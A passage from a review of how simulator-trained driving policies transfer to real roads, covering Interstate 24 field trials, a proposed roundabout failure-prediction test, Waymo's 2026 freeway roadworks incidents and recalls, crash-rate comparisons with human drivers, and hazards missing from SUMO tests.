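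Training used a single-lane simulator. The first car repeated a drive recorded on Interstate 24, and IDM cars followed the car with the learned controller. The reward favoured low fuel consumption for the whole line of cars and penalised very large gaps, because otherwise the car could minimise fuel use by stopping. With learned control in 4% of the cars, the controller chosen for the road cut simulated fuel use per mile by 17 to 23% in traffic with a stop-and-go wave. The saving was only about 3% at a bottleneck, and there was no saving in free-flowing traffic.

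The researchers tracked every passing vehicle with nearly 300 cameras on poles beside the motorway. Piccoli, writing a few months later, mentions only preliminary evidence of a significant effect. brainai-pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025), a third-party summary of a post by the Berkeley researchers, gives energy savings of 15 to 20% around the controlled cars. This second-hand figure is close to the simulated one, but the two may not cover the same traffic. Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, report that a single car in one of the four lanes made the surrounding traffic's speed steadier. Their controller followed a hand-designed feedback rule, so this result supports the general idea of smoothing traffic but not the transfer of a learned policy.

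The test is decent evidence that a policy trained in a simple simulator can control speed on a real motorway. A merging policy is harder to transfer, partly because merging leaves less time to correct a mistake. If a car on the motorway slows from 30 to 25 m/s, and a car driven by a learned policy 60 metres behind slows the same way one second later, the gap shrinks by 5 metres, to 55. In the roundabout entry above, the same delay would use up nearly all of the 1.1-second margin.

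Following a car also requires much less from other drivers. The driver in front doesn't have to make room, and if the learned car leaves too large a gap, somebody usually moves into it. The policy never had to judge whether another driver would yield, either in training or on the road. Earlier work on traffic waves had removed this problem on purpose. *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles* (2017) describes a test in which one controlled car shared a circular track with about 20 human drivers, and cites the track's lack of merging lanes and junctions as an advantage. According to Piccoli, the car cut fuel use by 43% and almost eliminated heavy braking.

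### Learned speed limits on the same motorway

A much longer trial has since begun on Interstate 24, in which a trained policy controls road signs instead of cars. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers*, trained the policy on eight simulated signs along a stretch of motorway upstream of a busy on-ramp. In March 2024 they gave the same policy control of 67 real signs along 17 miles in both directions. Every 30 seconds it chooses speed limits between 30 and 70 mph, mainly to warn drivers of a queue ahead.

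A mask stops the policy from choosing speed limits that would make the signs step down too steeply, and further rules correct limits that stray too far from the actual traffic speed, exceed the legal maximum or jump up and down between neighbouring signs. At signs without a special maximum, the rules left 98% of the policy's westbound choices unchanged over a whole day, but only 87% of its eastbound choices during rush hour, when the signs were most needed.

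Zhang and colleagues also measured how far the real traffic differed from the simulation, which few of these studies do. They compared samples of what the policy observed, such as traffic speeds and how much of the road was occupied. The simulation differed from every real day by more than the real days differed from each other. They call the policy robust because it seldom needed correcting despite this gap. That doesn't show that it made the road safer, however, and they don't report whether it affected crashes or travel times.

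### The missing experiment

The table compares what each test added to the conditions of training and what it left out.

| Test | What the policy controlled | New compared with training | Unchanged or left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model cars, 2018 | Speed of two cars | Physical cars and delays | IDM drivers, near-perfect sensing, same starting line-up |
| Model cars, 2019 | Speed of two cars | Physical cars and delays, random starting times | IDM drivers, near-perfect sensing |
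| Parma roundabout, 2020 | When to enter | Real car, sensors and drivers | Roundabout familiar from training |
| Parma streets, 2022 | Steering and speed | Real car and sensors, unfamiliar streets | Human dealt with other road users |
| Interstate 24 cars, 2022 | Speed, through cruise control | Real cars and drivers, several lanes | Drivers steered, merged and changed lanes |
| Interstate 24 signs, 2024 | Speed limits | Real traffic, many more signs | No control of any vehicle |

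Only the Parma roundabout test let a learned policy decide when to enter real traffic, and the researchers didn't predict how often it would fail there. Without a prediction, 100 successful entries show that the policy can work, but not whether its crash rate in the simulator is any guide to its crash rate in real traffic.

Simulation has a mixed record even for distinguishing good policies from bad ones. In Parma, the policy with the higher simulated crash rate was the one that proved unusable on the road. But the two steering policies both had perfect scores in simulation, and Jang and colleagues' two roundabout policies had nearly identical rewards. In each of these pairs, one policy worked in a physical vehicle and the other didn't.

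A better experiment would test at least two policies on a roundabout that none of them had trained on. The researchers would define failure to include more than crashes. For example, an entry could fail if the safety driver takes over, another driver has to brake harder than 3 m/s², the cars miss each other by less than a second, or the ego vehicle waits for more than a minute. Before testing the car, they would write down when the safety driver should take over, apply the same rule in the simulator, and publish a predicted rate for each kind of failure.

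Suppose the simulator predicts that a policy will fail in 1% of entries. If the prediction is correct, the policy should fail about ten times in 1,000 real entries, and the count would be between 4 and 17 about 98% of the time. If the true rate were 3%, the count would almost certainly be above 17. At 20 entries an hour, the test would take 50 hours of driving.

If the prediction failed, the researchers could use the recordings to look for the cause. They could rerun the same entries in the simulator with the car's recorded acceleration in place of the simulated acceleration, then do the same with the sensor errors, the delays and the other drivers' movements. The part of the simulator to fix first would be the one whose replacement brought the simulated failures closest to the real ones.

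Even a perfect match over 1,000 entries wouldn't establish a crash rate, because that is far too few entries, but it would show that the simulator gets the common failures right. No published roundabout policy described here has passed that test. In 2020 the Parma group had most of what it needed to run one: two policies with different simulated crash rates, a suitable car and permission to drive it in traffic. It would also have had to publish a prediction first and make about ten times as many entries.

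## Whether the tests contain the hazards of real roads

A policy that passed the roundabout trial just proposed could still drive into roadworks, because the trial doesn't include any. Roundabout and merge simulations concentrate on gaps and yielding, so their value as safety tests depends partly on whether driverless cars have trouble with those or with something else. Most of the public evidence comes from Waymo, the only American operator that publishes its driverless mileage.

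### Waymo's motorway record in 2026

Waymo's driverless taxis began using freeways around San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. The first known problems with roadworks occurred the following April. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), a filing with the US road safety regulator, lists six occasions in Phoenix, five of them on the same day, when cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

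Waymo paused motorway rides and in June recalled 3,871 cars to update their software. The update helped the cars recognise roadworks, gave roadworks more priority over other hazards, and made a car slow down if it might be in a construction zone. Waymo began returning cars to motorways on 25 June. Barmann (2026) reported at the end of July, in *Waymos Set to Return to SF Freeways Following Mishaps, Recall*, that its cars would be back on Bay Area motorways within days.

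Waymo's cars kept entering closed motorway lanes after the fix. Infobae's *Waymo retira 4.500 robotaxis en EE. UU* (2026) reports 11 such entries from 1 October. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a Waymo car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass police running a traffic break. In a traffic break, patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that somebody can clear debris or a crash ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). Waymo tightened its limits on motorway driving on 6 November, but three cars entered closed lanes on 9 November.

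California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's motorways on 11 November and announced the ban on 17 November. The DMV called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo suspended motorway rides nationally but kept testing on motorways with people behind the wheel.

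Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One covers closed motorway lanes and affects about 4,500 cars. Waymo was still working on the remedy when it announced this recall. The other covers junctions where an officer directs traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions but then briefly lost sight of the officer. Waymo had completed the update for this recall on 6 November. Infobae reported that, as of 25 November, Waymo still had to satisfy regulators about roadworks before returning to motorways.

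The DMV cited construction zones and a police traffic break, not failed merges. But a line of cones forces drivers to merge into the next lane, much as the end of a ramp does. The June recall report says the cars entered closed lanes because they failed to recognise the roadworks, gave too much priority to avoiding "other freeway hazards", or both. It doesn't say what those hazards were, but if they included cars in the open lane, trouble finding a gap may have contributed.

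Waymo says the closed-lane entries behind the November recall caused no collisions or injuries. A test that counted only collisions would therefore have recorded each entry as a success, even though people could have been working in the lane.

The entries were also rare. Waymo told CBS News that it provides more than half a million trips a week, and at that rate, 11 entries in the six weeks before the ban is about one per 270,000 trips, though the rate per motorway trip must be higher. They also came in clusters, such as the three cars at Burlingame. Cars running the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, so a road crew could face several driverless cars in a night, compared with an occasional careless human driver. The earlier formula for collision-free tests doesn't account for this, because it assumes that one episode's outcome doesn't affect another's.

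Unlike a policy trained only in SUMO, Waymo's system also learns from real driving. Its motorway record is therefore evidence about which hazards a test should include, but not about which training method is better.

### Crashes compared with human drivers

Despite these failures, Waymo's cars crash much less often than people do on city streets. By June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) without a human driver. Waymo compares their injury crashes with the number that average human drivers would have had over the same distance. The table shows this comparison for some of the main types of crash.

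| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | −96% |
| Sideways between vehicles, as in a lane change | 68 | 12 | −82% |
| One vehicle into the back of another | 169 | 88 | −48% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | −97% |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | −93% |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 | −86% |
| All injury crashes | About 1,020 | About 180 | −82% |

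Intersection and sideways crashes, the types most closely related to judging gaps and yielding, would make up about 46% of human drivers' injury crashes, compared with about 15% of Waymo's. The figures don't account for who was at fault, so Waymo's cars may be good at judging gaps, good at avoiding drivers who misjudge them, or both.

The human figures come from police-reported crashes in the same areas. Waymo adjusts them for where its cars drive and for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that people don't report. The method can't adjust for some factors, such as time of day. Some of the human drivers were drunk or tired, so beating their average doesn't show that the cars drive better than a sober, attentive person. The analysis is Waymo's own, but it uses peer-reviewed methods and anyone can download the data.

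More importantly, the comparison leaves out motorways because Waymo has driven too few miles on them. It therefore provides no evidence about motorway merges, and the numbers in the table would not change however often a car entered motorway roadworks.

An outside study also found fewer crashes. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research group, read companies' crash reports and judged which crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers, who drove about 222 billion miles in the same places (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). The rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 35% lower in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where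 the sample was small.

Waymo's cars rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, and were rear-ended 40% less often. The second figure is some evidence against the worry that driverless cars often get hit because they brake unpredictably. Teoh and colleagues limit their findings to the driverless vehicles they studied, and their data end before Waymo began its motorway service.

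*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compares the mix of crash types instead of the crash rate, so it doesn't need mileage data. It covers 828 incidents involving automated vehicles from 2021 to 2024, and compares those involving driverless cars with a national sample of human drivers' crashes. The share of crashes that involved a turn across another vehicle's path was less than half as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. For turns into another vehicle's path, which are closer to a roundabout entry, Jang found no difference that was consistent across all the definitions tried.

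Sideswipes between vehicles going the same way are probably the crash type closest to a failed merge. In these crashes, the driverless car was stationary at impact in 65% of cases, compared with 6% for human-driven cars. A stationary car isn't taking a gap, although it may have stopped in a bad place. These results depend on a language model that sorted the companies' own crash descriptions into types, and its labels matched the coded federal data only 74% of the time.

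Stopping in a bad place seems to be a recurring problem. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* reviews 78 crashes involving driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 12 more, another vehicle hit a stopped Waymo from a different direction. When Waymo's cars made mistakes, they were nearly always too cautious.

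One of those crashes happened at a motorway merge. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car that wasn't approved for motorways onto US Route 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge. It stopped in the right-hand lane about 30 metres past the on-ramp, where there was no hard shoulder. Four vehicles coming off the ramp got around it. After more than two minutes, a fifth driver tried to do the same and hit a pickup truck in the next lane. The truck went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two people in the truck complained of back pain.

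The Waymo wasn't hit and didn't misjudge a gap. A merge test that tracked only the ego vehicle would have recorded that the car stopped and ran out of time without a collision. A useful test would also have to count crashes between other vehicles and include simulated drivers that can crash into each other.

This evidence suggests that judging gaps and yielding are not the main source of Waymo's remaining problems on city streets. Testing them is still useful, because such crashes may be rare only as a result of Waymo's hard work on them, and a newer company's cars might still have them often. We can't determine from the crash comparisons whether gaps and yielding are the main problem at motorway merges.

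### Roundabouts in the crash data

It is even harder to find out how driverless cars perform at roundabouts. Waymo sorts crashes into 11 types, none of them specific to roundabouts. A researcher could use the crash locations in its public data to find crashes at known roundabouts. The data also include the miles driven in small areas of each city, but calculating a crash rate per entry, as a simulator does, would require the number of trips through each roundabout.

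Other operators publish less. According to Understanding AI, Tesla redacts nearly all the important details from its federal crash reports, including the description of what happened. Apollo Go, a large Chinese robotaxi service, said in February 2026 that it had driven more than 118 million miles without a driver, but the Chinese government releases no crash data. These sources therefore provide no roundabout crash rate to compare with one from SUMO.

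### What a standard test leaves out

In a standard roundabout or merge test, the policy receives accurate positions, the other road users are cars, every lane is open and the ego vehicle's software is assumed to work. Researchers could add many of the missing hazards to SUMO, though often only partly.

| Missing hazard | Example from driverless cars | What SUMO could test | What needs another test |
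|---|---|---|---|
| Perception errors | Failing to recognise roadworks | Decisions based on wrong or missing positions | How often real sensors make these errors |
| Pedestrians and cyclists | Waymo's 16 injury crashes with them | Yielding to people who cross at an entry or exit | Spotting them and judging what they intend |
| Temporary signs and cones | Driving into closed lanes | Leaving a closed lane in time | Recognising signs and misplaced cones |
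| Police directions | Trying to pass a traffic break | Staying behind a slow, weaving patrol car | Recognising police lights and hand signals |
| Software faults | Stopping just past an on-ramp | How a sudden stop affects other traffic | How often the car's software fails |

SUMO can test what the policy decides about most of these hazards once it has the right information, but not whether the car's sensors and software would provide that information. Some researchers have added part of what is missing. TeraSim puts careless pedestrians, cyclists and construction zones into SUMO, and Capasso and colleagues hid or shifted simulated cars to imitate sensor errors.

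Lane closures are a good hazard to add because they need few changes to an ordinary merge test. Suppose cones close the ego vehicle's lane 200 metres ahead. At 25 m/s, the car would reach them in eight seconds unless it found a gap in the next lane or braked. The test should count any entry into the closed section as a failure, even without a collision. Researchers can't simply mark the lane as closed to the ego vehicle, because SUMO would normally keep the car out and hide the policy's mistake. The test could reveal a policy that drives through cones to avoid braking hard in traffic, which may resemble one of the two causes in Waymo's June recall. It couldn't reveal the other, a failure to recognise the roadworks, because the simulator would give the policy their exact location.

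A police traffic break is harder to add because most policies have no way to identify one. The merging policy by Yan and colleagues receives only positions, speeds and headings, so a patrol car would look like any slow driver who keeps changing lanes. The policy might earn more reward by overtaking it. The researcher would have to add an input for flashing police lights and penalise the policy for passing the patrol car while they flash. A separate test, with camera images or on a closed track, would have to check that the car sets this input correctly at night, in rain and when a lorry blocks the view. Hand signals need the same kind of test with real people, and the officer should sometimes disappear from view, as in the collision that led to Waymo's recall.

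Software faults also need two kinds of test. Engineers could use SUMO to stop the ego vehicle just past a ramp for two minutes and measure the effect on other drivers, as long as some of the simulated drivers can misjudge a gap. But SUMO can't predict how often a routing error will put a car there. To estimate that, engineers have to test the car's full software and study its failures on the road. Testing one faulty car at a time would also miss the worst case, in which a fault affects many cars at once. In Wuhan, China, a malfunction stopped at least 100 robotaxis in the road, according to Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*.

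Any list of hazards will be incomplete, and a hazard left out of the simulation never occurs there. In May 2026, Waymo recalled cars that might slow down for a flooded lane on a fast road but not stop, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an earlier recall of cars that stopped for a school bus but set off again while its lights were still flashing. An ordinary merge test would have missed this failure to yield, because it checks whether a car can judge a gap, not whether it obeys a legal signal.

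Developers can at least turn each known failure into a permanent test, with many variations, and repeat it after every software update. One repair wasn't enough in either the school bus or the roadworks case. The Straits Times reports that most of the school bus violations under investigation happened after Waymo said it had installed the fix, and Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes again within months of the June recall. Roadworks tests would have to include real cones and signs as well as simulated lane closures, since a policy that always stays out of closed lanes in SUMO can still fail to detect a closure on the road.
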